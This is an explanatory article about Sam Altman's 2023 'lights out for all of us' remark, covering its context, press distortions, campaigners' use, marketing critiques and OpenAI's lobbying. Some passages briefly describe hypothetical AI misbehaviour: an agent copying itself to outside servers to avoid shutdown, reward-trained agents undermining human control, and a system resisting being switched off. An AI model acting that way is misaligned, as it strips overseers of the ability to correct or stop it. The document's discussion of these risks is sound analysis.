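# Sam Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark on the worst case of AI

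## What Altman said in January 2023, and in answer to what

At a public interview in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described the bad case for artificial intelligence as "lights out for all of us". OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT six weeks earlier. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. People have since quoted the phrase as an insider's warning, as advertising, and as a baseline for measuring how Altman's tone has changed. They often fail to separate what the sentence claims from whether Altman meant it and whether it is true. What it claims depends on his exact words and the question he was answering.

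### The evening

StrictlyVC, a media company that covers venture capital, hosted the event, and its founder, Connie Loizos, interviewed Altman. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a feature in Fortune magazine, describes a standing-room-only crowd of investors, technology workers and journalists on the 46th floor of the Salesforce Tower. They wanted to hear about ChatGPT, which more than a million people had tried within five days of its release, and about a rumoured investment by Microsoft. That deal, worth as much as $10 billion, was announced less than two weeks later.

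StrictlyVC posted the recording in two parts, one mostly on Altman's investments and one on AI. The AI part was online by 18 January, when Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023) reproduced its description. *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) is a transcript of that part, generated from the video by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. It has no speaker labels and garbles names (ChatGPT appears as "ChachiPT"), but it includes the false starts and asides that journalists remove, some of which matter here.

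Altman also said in the interview that rumours about GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, had led people to expect an AGI, and that they would be disappointed because "we don't have an actual AGI". His bad case was therefore about systems that did not yet exist, not about ChatGPT.

### The answer

Loizos then took questions from the audience. Someone asked when a fusion power plant would produce electricity economically. The next person wondered whether Altman was allowed to answer, and asked for his "best case scenario for AI and worst case", or, more pointedly, what he would and would not like to see.

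Altman began with the best case, which he called "so unbelievably good" that he had trouble imagining it. With AI, he said, people might discover more new knowledge in one year than humanity had in 70,000. They might launch probes to the whole universe and find out what is going on there. They might also have "unbelievable abundance", and systems that help resolve deadlocks and let everyone live their best lives. He added that anyone who started talking about this would sound like "a really crazy person".

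He then said that "the bad case" was "lights out for all of us", adding mid-sentence that he thought this was important to say.

Altman did not elaborate, and his remark included no probability, date or mechanism. He also did not use the word "extinction". "All of us" makes extinction the natural reading, but the words could also describe a permanent collapse of civilisation, or perhaps a future in which people survive without any say over what happens to them. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for such outcomes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Taken strictly, Altman asserted only that the bad case is total, which someone could say whether they put its chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

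Altman immediately added that he was "more worried" about "an accidental misuse case in the short term". He began to describe a person getting hold of something "super powerful" but broke off to say that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He also criticized "traditional AI safety thinkers", who he said reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what an AGI will be like. He named nobody and did not say what they reveal, but he presumably meant that they project human motives onto machines.

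By contrast, Altman said he could see the misuse case "clearly". He therefore thought it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work", and he wanted much more of it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

Altman ended his answer with a claim about research that gets far less attention than the "lights out" remark. He said many people treat AI capabilities and AI alignment as "orthogonal vectors", meaning that progress on one brings no progress on the other. On that view, capabilities researchers are bad and alignment researchers are good. Altman granted that this sounds reasonable but rejected it, saying of capabilities and alignment that "they're almost the same thing". He said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies ChatGPT, was going to solve these problems, and that progress on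 capabilities had already let OpenAI make its systems safer, and vice versa.

He gave no example, but ChatGPT's history suggests one. According to Kahn, OpenAI had found it tricky to get its earlier model GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. A team therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, with human dialogue as the feedback. This work improved alignment, in the modest sense that the model did what the user meant, and also gave OpenAI a hugely popular product. But success in getting a chatbot to follow instructions is weak evidence about a system more capable than the people training it. The claim is also in tension with Altman's plea a moment earlier, because if the two kinds of research are nearly the same, a company racing to improve its models is already doing much of the safety work he wanted.

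### Other remarks from the same evening

Before the audience questions, Altman had defended OpenAI's practice of releasing successively stronger systems. He said the responsible way to introduce the technology was "very gradually", so that people, institutions and policymakers could get used to it while the stakes were still fairly low. He did not want to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". He also promised that OpenAI would sit on its technology for "much longer than people would like".

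Right after the "lights out" answer, Altman was asked how far away AGI was. He replied with a two-by-two grid of the time until takeoff begins (short or long) and the speed of takeoff (slow or fast). Takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He hoped for a short timeline with a slow takeoff, which he thought was the safest of the four combinations and the one under way. His preference for a slow takeoff follows from his case for gradual release, since a slow takeoff leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. He did not explain why a short wait should be safer than a long one.

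Later, someone asked Altman how he thought about safety in fields such as autonomous vehicles. He said engineers of such narrow systems can draw on seven or eight decades of experience in building safe technology, even if it transfers imperfectly. He considered AGI safety "really different" and worth studying separately, because so much depends on it and because "irreversible situations are so easy to imagine". This is the closest he came that evening to explaining "lights out". Car makers can learn from crashes, but nobody could apply the lessons of an irreversible failure that reached everyone. For the same reason, gradual release protects people only if small failures come first and developers can learn from them.

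### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Altman's answer touched on several different dangers, and later arguments about it turn on telling them apart.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse as people applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values. A fraudster might, for example, have a chatbot write thousands of personalised scam emails. The document defines misalignment as AI behaviour that is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. An AI agent told by a company to cut costs might cancel safety inspections that nobody had thought to protect, even though no one meant any harm.

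Loss of control is a possible result of either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An example would be an agent that copies itself to outside servers before its operators can shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively cede control, as a government might if it handed decisions to AI systems one by one until its officials could no longer manage without them.

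"Accidental misuse" does not fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI's definition of misuse is mostly about wrongdoing, but a well-meaning user can have an accident, and a powerful system that does something disastrous its user never intended looks much like a misaligned one. The researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the boundary between misuse and misalignment will blur further. Once AI systems are agents, he argues, misusing one will largely consist of telling it to act autonomously, and the results will look much the same as if the agent had gone wrong on its own. If Ngo is right, Altman's short-term worry and the catastrophe he mentioned just before it are less separate than they sounded.

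Altman gave no probability, and none of these definitions includes one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it could be.

### How the press changed it

The reports that made the remark famous altered it in small ways, and a few of the changes affect the meaning.

Sources differ on who asked the question. Jackson (2023), in *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario*, a Business Insider article of 25 January, wrote only that Altman "was asked" about the best and worst cases. An updated version of 5 July, Business Insider's *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT says the worst-case* (2023), names Loizos as the questioner. The *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* transcript suggests it was a member of the audience, because Loizos had just invited questions from the crowd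 and the speaker opens with "Hey Sam thank you". This has some bearing on whether the line was a planned talking point, since a question from the audience is harder to arrange than one from the host, though the chief executive of an AI company could certainly have anticipated this one.

Fortune changed the sentence, which Kahn prints as "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us". Altman said "bad case"; "worst case" was the questioner's expression. The difference is slight, but a worst case is by definition the far end of a range, while "the bad case", set against "the good case", can sound like one of two possible outcomes. Altman also attached "I think" to his aside about the importance of saying this. In Fortune's version, it softens the prediction instead. Kahn writes that Altman was responding to a question about the best case and then "abruptly" returned to dystopian themes,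 but the question had asked for both the best and worst cases.

A day later, in a follow-up for the same magazine titled *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, Bove (2023) wrote that Altman considered the technology's future "a toss-up". That suggests roughly even odds, but Altman had given no odds. In June, Shin (2023), also in Fortune, wrote that the worst case "could be" lights out for humanity, whereas Altman had said "is".

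The most misleading variant is Jimenez's PC Gamer headline, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out for all'*, which joins two worries that Altman named one after the other. The body of the article quotes them as separate sentences, as he spoke them. The confusion is partly understandable, because Altman never said what would cause the bad case and mentioned misuse next. But he said he was "more worried" about misuse "in the short term", which contrasts it with the bad case and identifies it as the nearer problem.

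### What Altman had said in 2015

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running the startup incubator Y Combinator and published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was ranking threats by severity, and he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. His answer eight years later also distinguished a total catastrophe from a lesser but more likely danger.

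The post also explains how AI could wipe people out, which the 2023 sentence does not. Altman argued that the machine need not be evil. More probably, it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and pursues some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. He compared this to hand-washing, since people bear bacteria no ill will but do not want them in the way. He added that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. Today this would be called misalignment leading to loss of control. He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. His 2023 jibe about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil is therefore a little puzzling, because the argument he had endorsed in 2015 did not involve such an AI either.

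That June he made the joke that journalists still pair with "lights out". Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in*, reported for Business Insider that Altman said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Shin calls the line "at least partially in jest". Yet in the same interview Altman said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took him seriously. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that $100 billion was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own grant programme.

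Joke or not, Altman's 2015 line included a high likelihood, while his January 2023 sentence included none. By then he had also begun to argue that going without AGI was dangerous. In July 2022 he tweeted, in a message that Kahn quotes, that AGI "is probably necessary for humanity to survive" because humanity's problems seemed too big to solve without better tools.

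## The remark as a warning from an insider

Plenty of people outside the AI industry had already said that AI might kill everyone. Campaigners quote "lights out for all of us" because the head of a leading AI company said it. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and they present Altman as an insider who has seen the danger firsthand.

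### ControlAI's list of quotations

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, keeps a web page of quotations about AI from well-known people. Altman comes first, with eight quotations listed from newest to oldest, and "lights out" is the sixth. The five newer ones are his one-word reaffirmation in October 2025 that superintelligence is the greatest threat to humanity's existence, two lines from June 2025 about building it, a statement on extinction that he signed in May 2023, and his February 2023 warning that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". The two older ones are the joke and the blog post of 2015.

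Altman did not say what would cause "lights out for all of us," though he may have had misalignment in mind. Read together, the quotations make him seem to have been describing one danger for ten years, because a reader who sees "lights out" right after a sentence about misaligned superintelligence will assume that misalignment is the cause.

ControlAI quotes only the sentence about the bad case. It leaves out the "unbelievably good" case just before it and the remarks that followed, in which Altman said he was more worried about misuse in the short term, made a jibe at safety thinkers and called for more alignment work. Without the misuse worry and the jibe, Altman sounds more like an ally of the campaign than he was. But the call for alignment work would have helped the campaign's case, so the compilers may simply have wanted a short quotation. Shin, who compiled a similar list for Fortune,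 included the sentence about misuse.

This treatment distorts the 2015 joke more, because nothing on the page marks it as even partly a joke. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that the line spread online as "a viral warning stripped of its original intent". It advises readers to ask when someone said a frightening thing, in what context, and about what problem. ControlAI does give a date and a source for each quotation, so a careful reader can look these up.

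### Other writers who quote it

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* uses the remark to argue that people should be alarmed when the chief executive of a powerful AI company says his product might kill them, even if they don't believe him. Its author, who is sceptical that AGI will kill everyone, compares this to a neighbour called Tom saying that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the apartment complex. Someone who suspected Tom of lying would still be right to call the emergency services.

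However, the essay wrongly states that Altman "was asked about whether AGI could destroy humanity", when the questioner had asked for the best and worst cases. This matters to the argument because anyone who agrees to describe a worst case has to name something bad, whereas Altman could have answered no to the other question.

A second essay, Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, quotes Altman's good case as well as his bad one, and attacks both. Citing his 2017 blog post "The Merge", it argues that humanity would also disappear in the utopia he welcomes.

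A commentary in Capital Brief cites the remark alongside the 2015 joke and the 2023 statement on extinction, and stresses that the executives signed the statement voluntarily. The line has also become familiar enough to be attributed to interviews where Altman never said it. When a Gizmodo writer asked ChatGPT what Altman had said about rogue AI on Joe Rogan's podcast, it gave the quotation "This could go really, really wrong… like lights-out wrong". The writer could not find those words in the episode's transcript and identified the StrictlyVC interview as the likely source.

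### The argument and its weak points

The argument is that Altman knows the technology and, because he sells it, has a reason to play down its dangers, so his admission is stronger evidence than the same words from an outsider. On this view, if even the builders accept that the worst case is everyone's death, the public may demand restraint. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* takes this approach without quoting "lights out". It puts Altman first among the signatories of the 2023 statement, then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

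Altman has inside knowledge of AI, but it is of limited use for predicting the worst case. In January 2023 he presumably knew what GPT-4 could do, and the public did not. But his bad case concerned systems that nobody had built, and someone can be an expert at building AI without being an expert at forecasting its effects on the world. An aerospace engineer can give a failure rate for a jet engine because thousands of engines have run and some have failed, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

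Altman also expressed this fear in a blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, so it cannot have come from his work there. At most, campaigners can say that he still held it after years at the company, which gives the remark some weight as a warning.

The point about motive resembles a rule in many courts, which give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest because people seldom invent things that damage them. That weight depends on how much the statement hurts the speaker, and this remark seems to have done Altman little harm. Microsoft still went ahead with its investment. Some critics say such warnings even help sell the product, and if they are right, Altman's motives give no extra reason to believe him.

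Quoting more insiders strengthens the warning less than the length of ControlAI's page suggests, because they are not independent witnesses. The 2023 statement appears there four times, under Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever and Bill Gates. Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei all helped to found or run OpenAI, and people who have worked together for years tend to share assumptions. Still, their agreement shows that people who know the technology worry about it too.

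The step from a worst case to restraint is the weakest, because describing a worst case doesn't show how likely it is. The worst case for any flight is that everyone on board dies, but people fly anyway because they know how rarely that happens. In Truthdig's story about Tom, the caller needs no estimate of the odds because a visit from the emergency services does little harm. A ban on superintelligence, however, would forgo whatever good the technology might have done, and Altman had said in 2022 that humanity probably needs AGI to survive. His remark is therefore a fair argument for letting outsiders inspect what AI companies are doing, but a much weaker one for prohibition.

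### Why the probability need not be high

Advocates of restraint reply that when the loss is large enough, even a small chance of it is intolerable. They can put this in terms of expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

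That is more than the population of the United Kingdom. At one chance in a thousand the figure is still 8 million, and governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller disasters. Many advocates would add that extinction prevents every later generation from existing, which isn't counted in these figures.

Altman's remark supplies only the 8 billion figure, and only if "all of us" means that everyone dies. The 1% has to come from another source. At one chance in a billion, the same multiplication gives eight expected deaths, and his remark doesn't rule out odds that low. The calculation also leaves out any lives that AI might save, for instance by speeding up medical research. Someone who expects very large benefits could accept a risk that others would refuse, so the two sides have to argue about how likely both the catastrophe and the benefits are.

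### The reception on LessWrong

About a week after the interview, a user posted an edited transcript on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about existential risk discuss it. The comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* are a useful corrective to how campaigners later used the remark, because readers there had the whole answer and argued mostly about the parts that ControlAI omits.

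Some commenters welcomed Altman's answer. One thought it was great that he cared about safety and had "clear, testable beliefs about it". Another took it as a sign that the opposing camps differ mainly over how hard it is to prevent extreme accidents, not over values. But readers disliked his jibe that safety thinkers reveal a lot about themselves, and one accused him of "inventing a guy to be mad at".

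The most careful response was a long comment whose author had some sympathy for Altman and agreed that people on the forum say silly things, some of them based on analogies with humans. The commenter still found Altman's answer dismissive because it implied that anyone who thinks an AI might behave badly would behave badly themselves. The commenter gave this point a little weight, calling it "a tiny consideration", but thought it would be really worrying if OpenAI's culture absorbed that way of arguing.

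The same commenter put about a 50% chance on alignment concerns being "totally overblown", meaning that the problems either emerge too late to matter or turn out to be extremely easy to deal with. Altman still worried the commenter more than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, because an error in Altman's direction "would irreversibly disempower humanity". If Yudkowsky is wrong, people lose time and some benefits but can change course later. The commenter found Yudkowsky more frustrating, however, because he was in some sense on the commenter's own side and seemed so sure of himself.

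The commenter agreed with Altman that misuse does more of the harm in the short term, but thought the short term might be quite short. The harm from misuse also seemed small to the commenter beside, say, "a 3% risk of death in 10 years". Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. If a thief steals a model from OpenAI and runs it recklessly, the company might call that misuse, but it would be a catastrophe for humanity because the model was misaligned.

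Altman's claim that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing" drew as much criticism. One commenter accepted that a smarter system makes fewer blunders, such as accidentally causing a nuclear meltdown, and that some safety work makes products more useful. But the commenter mainly feared systems that are "trying" to cause harm, and argued that making AI smarter sooner does not help with those, because the less capable systems were never going to kill anyone. Another reader suspected motivated reasoning, since a world in which improving capabilities did not improve safety would be disastrous for OpenAI. Altman's commercial interest makes his reassurance less credible for the same reason that it makes his admission of danger more credible.

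### Insiders who said more

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Futurism judged Altman probably the most important signatory, but laughed at his signature because it thought he was probably doing more than anyone else alive to bring about advanced AI.

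For the insider argument, the statement is better evidence than the remark. Altman put his name to a written text, whereas in January he was answering a stranger's question on stage. The text uses the word "extinction", so nobody has to interpret "lights out". The signatories also call for action. But the statement contains no probability either, and the press again overstated it. The headline of *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) put the risk "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare", but the signatories had said only that it deserves priority alongside them.

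Employees of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, went further in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned on 8 September and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake, and said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all".

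Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Unlike Altman, Hubinger specified an outcome, a probability and a period, which give more than 800 million expected deaths in the calculation above. The argument about motive also fits Coxon and Hubinger better than Altman, because Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry, and Hubinger admitted in public that his employer had no solution to the problem he works on.

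Hubinger's figure is still a personal judgement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside a lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views.

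Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its non-profit board on 9 September, was more explicit about how uncertain such numbers are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. In his account, control could be lost because AI that automates AI research could speed up progress enormously within months, while training agents to maximize reward might lead them to undermine human control. His figures cannot be converted directly into expected deaths, because he wrote only that "most people could die" if control is lost.

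Ten weeks later, he spoke of "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of an AI takeover over the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This may be a smaller revision than the headline suggests, since 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He conceded that few people share this view.

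These three insiders all said much more than Altman did, and they responded in different ways. Coxon left the industry, Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Yet Altman's remark is often quoted as if the right response to it were obvious.

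## The remark as marketing, and other criticisms

Some critics say that talk of doom helps to sell AI, and others say that OpenAI does not behave like a company afraid of its own product. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that even Altman's good case would end humanity. Several of these critics object to how AI executives in general talk about extinction, so their arguments apply to Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark only as far as it is typical of such talk.

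### Doom as a sales pitch

The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt was quick to call the remark marketing. In her Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from about April 2023, she used Altman as her leading example of "AI Panic Marketing" and quoted "lights out" among several similar statements. She borrowed her argument from Joseph Bernstein's writing about Facebook. Critics had accused Facebook of helping political campaigns manipulate voters, and Bernstein pointed out that this made it more attractive to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt argued that a company that might create superintelligence appeals to investors and future employees in the same way.

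Brian Merchant had explained the commercial side more fully a few weeks earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He started from Altman's statement that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and did not quote the "lights out" remark. Merchant thought that fear makes people curious to try a chatbot, but that subscriptions would probably not bring in most of OpenAI's money. The company would have to sell to large businesses, and managers often buy automation because they fear their competitors will. He cited the historian David Noble, who found this pattern in factories in the 1970s and 1980s.

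The marketing explanation fits talk of AI taking jobs better than talk of extinction. Managers who fear falling behind a competitor may buy AI because they believe it is powerful, but believing that it will kill the staff of both companies gives them no further reason to buy it. Talk of extinction can help sales only indirectly, by making the technology sound impressive.

Serazio (2026) makes that indirect argument well in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to Silicon Valley's warnings in general. He jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations at around a trillion dollars, and he argues that investors would pay that much only for something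 extraordinarily powerful. But he grants that the risks may be real, and he says the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not".

Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he found included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. This counts a little against the charge, because when AI companies pay to persuade the public, they promise convenience. Doom might still work on investors. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, says that fear has "worked brilliantly" as a strategy, but it is hard to know how AI companies would have done without it. ChatGPT was already a huge success when Altman made this remark.

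Critics add that fear of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Merchant's examples are biased output, misinformation and the use of artists' work. Merchant was not referring to the misuse that worried Altman in the short term.

Richard Seymour makes a similar complaint in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He accepts that insiders such as Coxon believe what they say but doubts that they are right, because he thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. If so, a model could not plan to get rid of people. But Seymour allows that describing models as if they had goals may predict their behaviour well in tests. A system that reliably resisted being switched off would be dangerous whether or not it wanted anything.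 Seymour's argument about goals concerns how AI works, so its strength does not depend on whether anyone profits from fear.

Another version of the charge is that a large company may welcome regulation that a frightened public demands, because it can afford licences and audits that might ruin a small one. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode writes that AI companies want rules "making life harder on smaller or foreign companies" that compete with them.

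### Garrison Lovely's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely answered these arguments in December 2024. He argued that if frightening people were good for business, the heads of the richest technology companies would be doing it too, and most of them did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he replied "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called such fears overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found only one current head of a very large technology company, Elon Musk, who said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

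Lovely also looked at what people say in private. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he met Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg evidently thought fear was bad for business. An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with the main people involved, told Lovely that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This source was anonymous and worked in the industry, so the testimony deserves only moderate weight.

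The comparison is good evidence that the technology industry as a whole was not spreading fear for profit, but weaker evidence about OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia already had huge businesses in January 2023, and frightened lawmakers could only cost them money. OpenAI needed billions of dollars to build technology that did not yet exist, so it had more to gain from making that technology sound momentous. Lovely conceded that OpenAI had probably gained the most from such talk.

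One reader objected that Altman's behaviour fits someone who raised the alarm while it brought OpenAI funding and support, then played the risk down once that became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and it would not have been surprising for Altman to hold that view. Lovely also acknowledged that executives might have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing.

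Altman was speaking to investors shortly before the Microsoft deal, which gives some support to the view that the remark was marketing. But he also played down GPT-4 that evening, which would be odd if he were trying to sell OpenAI's technology.

Merchant did not claim to know whether the strategy was deliberate. Interviewed by Justin Hendrix in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), he described a feedback loop in which apocalyptic statements bring news coverage and the coverage encourages more of them. Hendrix put the opposite case, that social media executives had taken perhaps two decades, and many subpoenas from Congress, to explain the harm their products did, so a company that volunteers the dangers is surely doing what people want. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit for this, but asked why its most alarming claims had come just as it stood to make the most money.

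Merchant's question is fair, and Altman may have had a motive besides honesty. That does not show he was insincere, because people often say true things that also suit them. If critics treat candour as advertising and silence as a cover-up, nothing an executive says can count in his favour, so they need to look at what the company does.

### OpenAI's conduct

Early on 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman published a blog post that afternoon with a photograph of his husband and child. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". According to Fortune (2026), he also predicted that technological progress would make the future "unbelievably good", the same words he used for the good case in 2023.

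Casey Newton condemned the attack in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, but found the plea unconvincing. He wrote that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI as an existential threat to humanity and could hardly be surprised that people believed them. Newton quotes Altman's 2015 blog post and the 2023 extinction statement, but not the "lights out" remark.

His main complaint is about lobbying. Altman's post said that laws would have to change through the democratic process, yet Newton wrote that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn" when they tried to regulate AI. He gave these examples:

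- OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI companies, which the governor then vetoed.
- It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act.
- It had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a non-profit advocate for SB 53, a Californian bill on transparency. OpenAI was looking into whether Musk was directing or influencing non-profits.
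- It backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm, provided that it had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He thinks events have shown that the chief executives were honest about new risks, and points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had just found unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old software. His view is almost the reverse of the marketing charge, because he believes the warnings and wants the public to have more say as a result.

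Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes "lights out" in a response to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and complained about "doomers". Gizmodo replied that the executives had been the doomers themselves, at least when it was convenient. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better*, reports that Lehane also criticised people at the other extreme, who expect everyone to live in beachside homes and paint watercolours. Altman's 2023 answer had included something close to both extremes.

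In September 2026, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores made much the same charge as Newton. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in Massachusetts and other states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that his preferred policy was "to have one", and admitted that OpenAI did not yet. This hardly addresses Bores's point, because a company that reports its own incidents decides what outsiders learn, at least until the law requires otherwise, while a mandatory audit would let someone outside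 the company check.

Altman gives a better answer in his blog post. The Decoder quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power, and that it will work within the democratic process even when this is messy and slow. Lobbying is a legal part of that process, and someone who fears AI can still think a particular bill is badly written. But this defence works better for SB 1047 than for the Illinois bill, because people who think a catastrophe is possible do not usually start by trying to limit their own liability for it.

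OpenAI's lobbying is also a problem for Bode's version of the marketing charge. If executives talk about extinction to bring in strict rules that only large companies can meet, it is strange that OpenAI fights strict rules. The two accusations are consistent only if the company wants rules it has largely designed itself, and the Illinois bill is some evidence that it does.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies must stop work and try to stop everyone else if they believe their own warnings, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people for money. He compares their warnings to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames but that it can do nothing while less cautious car makers exist. He was mainly criticizing a June 2026 report by Anthropic, not Altman's remark.

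Newport's comparison overlooks the importance of competitors. Ford could remove the danger by recalling its trucks, but if OpenAI closed, its competitors would keep developing AI. A company that expects this may sincerely think it does more good by continuing to develop AI itself. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to continue anyway, and it gives no reason to oppose audits, which would bind competitors too.

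OpenAI's lobbying and litigation are better evidence about Altman's sincerity than the sales value of his words, because they cost money and have effects. Even so, people often act against their real beliefs, as smokers who fear cancer do. Neither criticism affects whether the worst case is possible. Smoke alarm companies, for example, profit from the fear of a real danger.

### The good case and "The Merge"

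Torres objects to the other half of Altman's answer, the good case. The essay, published in Truthdig in April 2026, relies mainly on a short blog post Altman wrote in 2017.

In *The Merge*, Altman thinks people and machines have already begun to merge, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise people may serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

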